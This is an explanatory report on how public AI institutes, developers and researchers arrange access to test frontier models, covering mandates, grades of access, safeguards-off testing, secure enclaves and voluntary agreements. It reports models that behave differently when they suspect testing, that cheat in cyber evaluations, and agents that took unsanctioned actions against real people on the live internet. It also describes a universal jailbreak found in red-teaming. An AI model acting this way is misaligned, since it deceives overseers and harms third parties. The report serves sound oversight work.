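# How public measurement institutes, AI developers, researchers and civil society work together to evaluate AI systems

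## Who measures AI systems, and what they need from others

AI evaluation means testing artificial intelligence (AI) models to find out what they can do, how reliably they do it and what harm they could help someone cause. Developers, the companies that train and release the models, test their own products. Since late 2023 governments have run tests too, through small public bodies with names like "AI Security Institute". These institutes have little of what a good test requires. Developers own the models, developers and cloud companies own most of the computing power, and the people who know what AI does in a hospital or a power station work there. Institutes therefore depend on partners, and much of what they can find out depends on the terms those partners agree to.

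### The parties

A developer such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind has access to its models before anyone else. It can also make versions that the public never gets, such as one without safeguards (the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop misuse). But it cannot judge its models impartially, because it earns money from them.

An AI institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (AISI). The United States has a unit in the Department of Commerce, called "the US centre" here because it has had three names in three years. Both can call on defence and intelligence staff. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued in November 2026 that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He was promoting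 a bill to make such reviews compulsory, so he had reason to understate what outside testers can do. But his point about clearances is hard to dispute when a test involves secret knowledge of weapons.

National measurement institutes are much older. They maintain a country's measurement standards, as the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) does in the United Kingdom and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does in the United States. NIST dates from 1901 and keeps official American time with atomic clocks, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). These institutes know how to state the uncertainty of a result and how to get two laboratories to agree on a number, but they have no frontier models of their own to practise on.

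Companies and public agencies that use AI know the work it is used for, but their records are often too sensitive to share. Universities and non-profit evaluators bring specialists, new methods and the freedom to publish, but they seldom have early access to a model or the money to run it for long. Commercial evaluators sell testing and need paying clients. Civil society groups, such as the AI Now Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation, mostly leave the testing to others and argue over which harms the institutes should look for and what powers they should have.

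NIST has tried to bring many of these parties together. Its AI consortium grew to more than 280 organisations, including technology companies, non-profits and state and local governments, and members may contribute expertise, products, data or models, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. A large membership is weak evidence of cooperation, though. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in 2026 that NIST had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

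### Measurement, evaluation, audit and certification

People use these four words loosely, but the differences between them affect who can do the work. One hypothetical example is a test of whether a new model can help someone attack a company's computer network.

A measurement consists of a number and an estimate of its uncertainty. Suppose testers build a practice network with 40 planted weaknesses and give an AI model ten attempts at each, with the same tools and time. It succeeds in 120 of 400 attempts, or 30%. If the attempts are independent, the usual 95% margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points either way. But if the model always exploits some weaknesses and never exploits the rest, the repeats add no information, so the effective sample size is 40 and the margin grows to about 14 points. In its publication AI 800-3, NIST argues that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical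 model for analysing their results. Doing so exposes this kind of problem.

Evaluation means judging what a test result means in practice. An evaluator asks, for example, whether a model with a 30% success rate gives a moderately skilled criminal something he lacked before, and whether anyone was defending the practice network. The evaluator also has to ask whether the testers got the most out of the model. This effort, called elicitation, includes better prompts, better tools, more computing time and sometimes further training. If elicitation was poor, a low score is weak evidence that the model is not dangerous.

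An audit compares what an organisation does with what it has promised to do. The auditor of our developer reads the company's rules, which require a filter on hacking requests and staff review of every alert. She then checks the logs to see whether the filter was on and whether staff reviewed the alerts. She may never attack a network herself. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 includes a similar check. Under its terms, reproduced in RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), each company engages an independent "auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls are "operating as intended". A developer with lax rules could pass such an audit and still sell a dangerous model.

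Certification goes further, with a recognised body attesting that a product or organisation meets a published standard. For the network-attack test, that standard would first have to define which tasks count and what score is too high. The accord's four commitments contain no such pass mark. One of the NIST consortium's task groups is preparing "zero drafts", early texts on AI testing that NIST will submit to private standards bodies, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. The AI institutes measure and evaluate, and the US centre's published list of duties does not include certification.

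### A model, computing power and realistic tasks

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) compares AI testing to car safety testing. The US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside into walls and shares the data with the public. It can do this because anyone can buy a car. An institute cannot buy an unreleased AI model or afford to train an equivalent, so it has to ask the developer for access.

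Even after a model is released, the version on sale may be unsuitable for testing. In the network-attack test, a model with its safeguards on may refuse, and the testers then learn nothing about whether it could carry out the attack. According to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give the US centre models with reduced or removed safeguards so that it can assess such capabilities thoroughly. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

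Open-weight models are an exception because their developers publish the parameters for anyone to download, so a tester needs nobody's permission. The US centre evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists a later assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. But a tester that runs a downloaded model on its own premises must obtain the chips to do so.

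The second need is computing power. The invented test above took 400 attempts, and each may occupy a model for hours. The testers will want to repeat the whole set with safeguards on, then with better tools, then on next month's version. Even public programmes that are much better funded than the AI institutes rely on industry for computing power. The Genesis Mission is a US Department of Energy programme to speed up science with AI, and around 15 federal agencies have committed more than 5 billion dollars to it. Industry has added 2.5 billion dollars' worth of computing power, model access, tokens (the units of text by which providers meter use) and other support, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Genesis does not evaluate models for safety, so its figures give only a rough idea of the sums involved.

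Money is less help in making tasks realistic. Testers learn little from a practice network that doesn't resemble real ones, and the people who run real networks have good reasons to keep strangers out. Government can fill part of this gap from its own resources. The US centre can test in classified settings under its agreements with developers, and it gets feedback from experts at several agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce. AISI works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

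To evaluate ordinary uses of AI, an institute needs a wider range of partners. The US centre signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support the evaluation of AI systems when the government buys them. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the centre is also working with OpenMined, a non-profit, to develop ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Test questions need protection too, because a model's score is unreliable if its developer trained it on them, even by accident. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) described a programme NIST opened in July 2026 that grades models on exclusive data.

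### Names and mandates since 2023

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute at the first AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* calls the institute the world's first with public backing. According to eWeek, its stated goal was to explore all the risks of AI, including social harms. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, at the same summit.

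Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes him as saying that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying that the focus had been on security from the start. The same announcement nonetheless dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's focus and added a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office on matters such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

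Kyle (2025) explained the division of labour ten days later in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Other programmes in his department would deal with bias. He had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. He also kept the concern that models could become dangerous without anyone misusing them, which the word "security" might seem to leave out. The AI Now Institute objected to the partnership with the defence laboratory, arguing that frontier models have cyber vulnerabilities that make them a national security risk in their own right.

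In Washington the break in tone was sharper. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and complained that "censorship and regulations" had passed for national security. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six duties. The centre is to:

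- develop security guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons;
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, and the state of international competition;
- look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in adversaries' systems;
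- coordinate evaluation methods with defence, energy, intelligence and other agencies;
- represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

Opinions differed on how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing from Harvard, saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, thought the new duties reflected an understanding that innovation and security go together. The centre's testing record supports Carson's view. Before it was renamed, the centre ran a joint pre-deployment evaluation (a test before public release) with its British counterpart, according to a NIST list of publications, and it continued to test unreleased models under its new name. Carvao has the stronger case about the centre's purpose, because NIST renegotiated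 its agreements with developers to fit the new directives, and the sixth duty makes the centre an advocate abroad for the industry it tests.

The international network that nine countries and the European Union founded in November 2024 also dropped "safety" from its name. In December 2025, it replaced "AI Safety Institutes" with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

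The latest American renaming changed the least. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI for the new term, and the legal analysis *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, published by Mondaq, concludes that it changes the terminology but not the scope of the law, at least until Congress acts. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its six duties are the same as in June 2025, except that "SI" replaces "AI" and "NIST staff" replaces the name of one NIST laboratory. By November the centre had also lost features that its mandate did not cover: it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

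### Form and size

The US centre is a unit inside a measurement institute. The Associated Press describes it as an independent division of the Commerce Department, but NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that the centre would continue to operate within NIST. NIST also still presents the centre's guidance as its own. This arrangement places AI testers alongside measurement specialists, but it does not make the centre legally secure. A bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding passed the House science committee only in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

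AISI is a directorate of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while NPL is a separate body. As Kyle's letter illustrates, a minister decides what AISI should test, instructs it, and informs Parliament afterwards. This arrangement is quick and keeps the testers close to policymakers, but a new minister can redirect them just as quickly. The American centre has hardly been more stable, having been renamed once by a cabinet secretary and once after a presidential order.

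The US centre receives 10 million dollars a year, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November 2026. That implies roughly 80 million dollars for AISI. The EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*, a secondary source, gives the same 10 million as the American institute's initial budget in March 2024. If that is right, the budget has not grown, even as the centre signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The budget probably understates what the centre can do, because it can also use other agencies' experts and developers' models. But 10 million dollars would buy little in the market for computing power, where industry's pledges to the Genesis Mission alone come to 250 times as much.

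## What access to a model means

When a developer lets an AI institute test a model, it also decides how much of that model the institute may use. Access can mean an ordinary customer account, a version without safeguards or a view of the numbers inside the model. Two institutes that both say they tested a model before release may have learned quite different things about it.

### The grades of access

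*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrows three terms from software testing. A tester with black-box access sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. White-box access covers everything inside the model, both the parameters, which training has fixed, and the activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes an input. It also allows the tester to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the tester chooses. The paper adds a fourth term, outside-the-box access, for access to documents, source code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests.

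Later writers have used these terms inconsistently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, in black-box access, while the table of access levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts it under grey-box. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as white-box access, *Frontier AI Auditing* classifies it as outside-the-box access, and Charnock and colleagues classify it as grey-box unless the tester can also define the training objective. Because readers learn very little from a report of "grey-box access", the table below classifies access by what the evaluator receives.

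| What the evaluator receives | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public product | The product gave these answers to these prompts on these dates | The underlying model lacks the ability |
| Higher query limits and token probabilities | A failure on the tested prompts has roughly this frequency, even if it is rare | Prompts that nobody tried are safe |
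| A version with safeguards reduced or removed | The model can do at least this much | The released product resists misuse |
| Visible chain of thought | A low score came from a refusal, an error or a stated suspicion of being tested | The model has no reasons that it leaves unwritten |
| Permission to fine-tune | An ability survives underneath the refusal training | An ordinary user could bring that ability out |
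| Parameters and activations | The model represents something internally that its answers do not mention | The model will act on what it represents |
| Documents or staff interviews about training | The developer reports having taken certain precautions, or having trained on certain data | The model behaves as the developer describes |

Token probabilities are most useful for measuring rare failures. Suppose a model gives a specific forbidden answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who can only collect answers needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the interface reports probabilities for text she supplies, she can calculate the 1-in-10,000 rate in a single pass by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. But that rate covers only the exact wording she supplied, and a model can usually produce the same answer in many other wordings.

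Seeing a model's chain of thought can change how a tester interprets a good result. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, told GPT-5.5 in effect that high scores might lead its developer to block its release. The model still answered correctly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in 52% of those samples, Apollo also found moderate or stronger signs in the reasoning that the model suspected its alignment was being tested. Without the reasoning, Apollo would have seen only the correct answers, which look reassuring on their own.

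Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that refusal training has hidden, so it gives a better estimate of the most a model could do. But if the tester's examples contain the dangerous knowledge being tested for, fine-tuning may add an ability the model lacked. The examples need to reduce refusals without supplying the answers.

Documents help testers decide where to look. They may show that the developer trained on the test questions, or that its staff have already tested thoroughly for one kind of attack. Developers often share much less. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI gave METR, another outside evaluator, only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

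### The argument over black-box testing

While lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave input and output testing as an example. Casper and colleagues called the claim unsubstantiated, and much of their paper argues against it. A language model has far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so black-box testers have to guess which ones matter. They often miss jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour. They also cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

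White-box testers can search for attacks more efficiently because they have access to gradients, which show how small changes to an input or to the model would alter the output. Testers can use gradients to improve an attack step by step. Attackers who could not see inside GPT-4 or Claude 2 produced some of the most effective attacks on them by using this method on an open-weight model and then trying the results on the closed ones. Evaluators with only black-box access can therefore get some of the benefits of white-box access, as long as open models resemble the one they are testing.

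Casper and colleagues also discuss sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's opinions. A black-box tester can pose as a conservative, then as a liberal, and compare the answers. If they match, she knows only that her questions produced no difference. A white-box tester can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably holds no information about the user's politics that it could act on. This is stronger evidence of safety than matching answers, though a badly built classifier would also fail.

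*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a milder position, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and discusses when auditors need more. It also notes that black-box tests work on any type of model, carry less risk than deeper access and show how the system would behave in practice.

The last of those advantages has weakened, because models can now often tell a test from real use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. Removing passages in which o3 speculated about being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Standard black-box access does not allow such editing.

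Reading the chain of thought will not catch every case either. Apollo cites Anthropic's study of its model Mythos Preview, in which tools that read activations found unwritten awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, while the model put such awareness into words at a rate of 0.8%. Apollo would benefit from the access it is asking for, but these figures come from Anthropic and from a project Apollo ran with OpenAI, and neither developer has an obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

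The evidence that white-box tools beat black-box ones in practice is more mixed. *AuditBench* (2026) tested how well AI agents with different tools could find 14 kinds of hidden behaviour that researchers had built into 56 models. Black-box tools did best overall, provided the researchers had built a good procedure around them. White-box tools helped with some of the models, but their raw output was too long and noisy for the agents to use until the researchers developed several stages of filtering.

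In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor looked for biases that researchers had planted in models' clinical reasoning. All three white-box methods helped it find racial bias, but one of them, steering (changing activations to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction), lowered the auditor's recovery score for age bias by 0.21. Black-box auditing succeeded more often on models that tended to state the bias in words (correlation 0.79).

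That correlation suggests that black-box testing works well when a model's text shows what drives its answers, and that evaluators need internal access most when it does not. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) is consistent with this. Its white-box method often found substantial bias where a standard black-box test found little, and a different black-box test then confirmed that the bias was real. The white-box method showed where to look, though a sufficiently clever black-box tester might have found the bias without it.

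This doesn't overturn the argument of Casper and colleagues, since a white-box evaluator can still run every black-box test. But it gives less reason to assume that an institute will learn more just because a developer has opened up the model. The institute also needs people who can use the tools, and time to adapt them.

### A refusal with safeguards on, an answer with safeguards off

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 50 requests for a working attack on the control software of a water plant. The model refuses all 50 with its safeguards on. When the same requests are sent with the safeguards off, it answers all of them, and 20 of the attacks work on a practice system.

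As in the earlier network-attack test, the refusals are evidence of some protection but tell us nothing about capability. If the 50 requests are a fair sample of what criminals would send, the true failure rate is probably below 6%. That estimate doesn't apply to a determined attacker, who keeps rewording his request until something works.

With safeguards off, the 50 answers show only that the model no longer declines. The 20 working attacks show that the model is capable of succeeding at least 40% of the time on these tasks, and better elicitation might raise that figure. They don't show how well the safeguards work, since the evaluator had switched them off. Together, the two tests show that only the safeguards keep the public from a working tool. If all 50 attacks had failed, a weak safeguard would matter much less.

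The evaluator should also find out which safeguard blocked a request. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that OpenAI has given outside testers the model with its normal filters, the model with filters disabled, and a "helpful-only" or base model with neither filters nor training to refuse harmful requests. If the model still refuses with its filters disabled, its training is responsible. The difference matters if someone steals the parameters, because filters run separately from the model and the thief can leave them out. Refusal training is built into the parameters, but Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed it.

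An evaluator has to attack a model's safeguards to learn how well they hold. AISI did this with GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern that made the model produce harmful cyber content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. Its testers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build software that applied the pattern automatically over long exchanges. OpenAI describes this episode in its playbook and concludes that a safeguard test should match the adversary that evaluators claim it covers. Testing with simpler prompts would support only a narrower claim. OpenAI also asks evaluators to state whether they are testing capability, testing safeguards or comparing models, which would make reports that give a single score much less confusing.

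### Time, query limits and the version tested

A tester with deep access for three days may learn less than one with shallow access for a month. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat time as a part of access, alongside the model and information about it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the Future of Life Institute, the longest continuous period that OpenAI had allowed an outside evaluator before a release was between two and three weeks.

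According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that went wrong. They find the obvious problems and may miss the rest. Limits on the number of queries have a similar effect, because a tester who runs out may be unable to tell a real difference from chance. Other kinds of better access can make up for some of this. Token probabilities, for instance, give evaluators more information from each query. Extra documents help less when the schedule is short, because evaluators have no time to read them.

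Longer tests leave more time for the model to change before release. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) note in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that pre-deployment tests typically use development checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved while work on it continues. OpenAI, for example, supplied early checkpoints of GPT-5 Thinking to outside assessors. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly during a test of 20 business days, so the evaluator's version may differ too much from the released one.

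Further training can add abilities, which would make the earlier capability result too low. It can also strengthen refusals or accidentally weaken them, so a safeguard result may be wrong in either direction. The developer may also change the software around the model without changing its parameters. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated cyberattack exercises when its software preserved the important parts of a long session. A tester whose version lacked that feature would have underestimated the product's abilities.

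If an early checkpoint can carry out an attack, the released model probably can too, unless the developer deliberately removed the ability. A checkpoint's failure is much weaker evidence about the released model. It would make sense to develop the tests on early checkpoints and repeat the most important ones on the final version, with its final filters and tools. For this, the developer must say which version is final and leave enough time to test it before release. OpenAI's playbook recommends that reports identify the model, its settings, tools and safeguards. Readers also need to know what the developer changed after the evaluation, which only the developer can tell them.

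### Why developers limit access, and what might change their minds

A model's parameters contain most of what its developer paid for in training, and a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, list model theft first among seven security risks of outside testing. The others include reconstruction of a model's capabilities, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that lasts longer than it should. Google supported the project, which excluded government regulators and so does not directly measure the risk from an AI institute. The risks are real, though, and the list came from workshops that included evaluators as well as developers.

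Even modest access can reveal trade secrets. Researchers have used token probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. An evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A dishonest tester could use a version without safeguards to plan a real cyberattack. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time that the developer would rather use for the next release.

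Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because developers regularly hire one another's researchers. They add that financial auditors handle secrets under contracts, professional standards and the threat of legal penalties. This is a fair answer on trade secrets, but it is less convincing on theft by a foreign intelligence service, which could target an evaluator with weaker computer security than the developer's.

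The main technical response is structured access, in which the evaluator works through an interface and the parameters stay on the developer's servers. Some forms of it are already in use. Developers have let outsiders fine-tune models, adjust how the models choose tokens and see token probabilities. OpenAI says that METR and Apollo Research have had access to reasoning traces in its evaluations since GPT-5. OpenAI also invited a panel of subject-matter experts to work with a helpful-only model. The versions with weakened safeguards that the US centre receives are another example of structured access.

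Casper and colleagues propose a fuller form of access, an interface through which evaluators could run any white-box analysis without being able to copy the model. They concede that designing one is an unsolved problem. Sharing a small subset of the parameters may be harmless, but some combinations of parameters and activations would let an evaluator reconstruct what the developer wanted to hide. They suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests. Apollo Research asks for a simpler rule. Outside evaluators would get every kind of access the developer's own testers had used, unless the developer could show that the evaluators did not need it.

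The physical alternative is a secure room on the developer's premises, where evaluators would have full access to the model but no means of taking it away. Nuclear inspection is a precedent, as the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit facilities in person. The idea seems largely untried for frontier models. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access to a closed model. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), only evaluators with deep ties to a developer, such as those working as its employees, tend to get direct access to the parameters. Secure rooms also scale poorly if many evaluators need them. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine scrutiny will require scalable technical infrastructure and simpler bureaucratic procedures.

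An institute, like a developer, may have information to protect. It may not want the developer to see its test questions, especially if they draw on classified knowledge. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) defines a "mutual privacy problem" as one in which each side wants something that the other wishes to keep private. If the institute sends its questions through the developer's interface, the developer can see them. The institute could avoid this by running the model itself, but the developer would then have to hand over the parameters, which would expose the model.

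A secure enclave is meant to protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's questions. It is a processor that encrypts everything in its working memory, so that even the company operating the computer cannot read it. The manufacturer builds secret keys into the chip, which uses them to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Each party compares that fingerprint with the one it expects. If they match, the developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions. The enclave runs only code that both parties have approved, returns summary scores to the evaluator and shuts down.

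OpenMined first tried this in 2024 with AISI and Anthropic, according to its *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset, so neither side risked exposing a secret. In August 2026, Google DeepMind supplied a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The research institute AVERI tested it with unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI institute then used its own prompts, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. In Google DeepMind's account, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) suggest that the method could suit government bodies with highly sensitive tests.

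The arrangement still requires trust. Trask and colleagues explain that its guarantees fail if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. Google owned both the model and the cloud in this pilot, so the evaluators relied on the chip makers being independent of Google. A flaw in the enclave's software could also expose either side's secrets. The pilot hid the questions from Google, but the evaluators sent prompts and received summary scores, which gave them no deeper look at Gemini. An institute that wants to read a model's reasoning or activations would need the developer to agree to let the enclave release more.

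The US centre is working with OpenMined on methods of this kind, and NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the work as research. Most evaluators still have to ask developers for each kind of access. The think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues in *Evaluation Awareness* that METR, Apollo Research and the US centre lack the time and access they need for rigorous tests. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer fine-tuning, token probabilities and more detailed information without significant security risk. Developers have provided each of these to someone before, so willingness and staff time are probably bigger obstacles than technology.

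## Access by voluntary agreement

Neither AISI nor the US centre can order a developer to hand over an unreleased model, so both depend on developers to supply them voluntarily. Developers benefit because government testers may know things about weapons and cyberattacks that company staff don't, and because cooperating gives politicians one less reason to regulate them. In exchange, developers give up staff time, some secrecy and a little control over their release dates.

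### From notice to publication

A pre-deployment evaluation has seven steps: notice, scoping, delivery, testing, a private report, the developer's response and publication. The dates that follow are from an invented example in which a developer already has an agreement with an institute and plans to release a model on 30 June.

In early May the developer tells the institute roughly when the model will be ready and where it has improved most, so that the institute can free staff and prepare tests. After the American executive order of June 2026, the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release timetables should allow for up to 30 days of government access (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). A developer that has left no time for this will see every request for another week of testing as a threat to the launch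 date.

Next, in mid-May, the two sides agree on which risks to test, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The institute asks for one version of the model with safeguards and one without, and for enough queries to complete the tests. It should also write down which results would worry it before it sees the scores. Otherwise, the developer can complain that the institute chose its threshold to fit them.

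On 1 June the developer gives the testers access to the model, probably through an interface on its own servers. The testers spend a day or two checking that they have the right version, that the tools work and that the filters are off.

Testing takes up most of June, and running the attempts is easier than checking the results. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to read what a model did before they count a success. AISI has also shown that the usual caps on an agent's computing budget affect how capable it appears. A test with a low cap may miss what a patient criminal with more money could do with the same model.

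The institute sends its private report on about 22 June. The findings may still reach a fair number of readers, because AISI uses them in its dealings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to a UK government factsheet. The developer needs enough detail to reproduce each problem, which the institute may find difficult to give if the test drew on classified knowledge.

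That leaves the developer about a week to respond. It may show that a result came from a faulty test. It may repair a safeguard and ask the institute to attack it again, limit who gets the model, postpone the release or go ahead without changes. A week is too short for much retraining, so the most likely changes are to filters and the rules on who may use the model. The institute can object but cannot block the release.

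On 30 June the developer releases the model with a system card, a document describing the model's tests and risks. The institute may publish its own account that day, weeks later or never, depending on what the agreement allows.

### What the two sides have to settle

Most disputes that could arise during those eight weeks are easier to settle beforehand. The table compares the terms an agreement needs with what NIST disclosed in May 2026, when it announced the US centre's newest agreements.

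| Term | What the parties must decide | What NIST disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which risks and models, and whether testing continues after release | Evaluation before and after release, and research, with national security as the main concern |
| Timing | How much notice the developer gives, and how long access lasts | Access comes before release, with no minimum period |
| Confidentiality | What the institute must keep secret, and for how long | No details |
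| Security | Where the model runs, who may log in and what happens after an accident | The agreements support testing in classified environments |
| Who sees the results | Which agencies, companies and foreign governments | Evaluators from across government may take part |
| Review of the text | Whether the developer may correct errors, remove secrets or block publication | No details |
| Leaving | How much notice either side gives, and what the institute may keep | No details |

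NIST described the agreements in general terms and did not reproduce their text. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a full account of the security arrangements would help a thief. It is harder to see a reason to withhold how much notice a party must give before leaving, or whether a developer may edit the institute's report.

Readers of a report need to know about the developer's right to review it more than any other term of the access agreement. If the developer can only point out factual errors, its review improves the report. If it can also remove trade secrets, someone has to decide what counts as one. If it can block publication, the public will mostly see favourable results and won't be able to tell why the institute has published nothing about a model.

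The exit terms matter for a similar reason. A developer might withdraw from a test that is going badly. Unless the agreement lets the institute disclose that the test began and did not finish, outsiders may never learn that it took place.

Security terms have to protect third parties as well as the developer. In one AISI cyber test in July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest, both in configurations their developers did not sell. A developer that gives out a version with fewer safeguards therefore has to consider how well the recipient can contain it.

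The US centre, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for such incidents on 16 October. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists several that could be used directly in an agreement. Testers should let an agent reach only approved network addresses, use computers that they discard after one test where possible, and preserve the model and test environment for investigators if something goes wrong. The practices are not binding, but a developer could make them a condition of access.

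### The American agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024, with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. That autumn, the American and British institutes used the agreements to jointly test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

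Both companies later renegotiated their agreements. NIST attributes the changes to Secretary Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. It has not listed the changes, but its description of the agreements' purposes gives a clue. The agreements are meant to encourage voluntary improvements to products. They are also meant to give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of "the state of international AI competition", so a developer that signs supplies economic intelligence as well as a model for safety tests.

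Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026 to let the US government test their AI models. Tom's Hardware concluded in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that every major American frontier developer now took part. That depends on whether Meta counts as one, since it is not among the five companies that have signed.

NIST gives the figure of more than 40 completed evaluations directly after a sentence about testing before release, assessment after release and "other research", so it is not a count of pre-deployment evaluations alone. The figure also gives little information about how long the centre had with each model or whether any developer changed its plans as a result.

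The combination of models with reduced safeguards, classified testing and feedback from the TRAINS Taskforce suits a small institute. The centre does not need its own expert on every weapon if it can show the model to experts at other agencies, though involving each additional agency increases the risk that secrets will leak.

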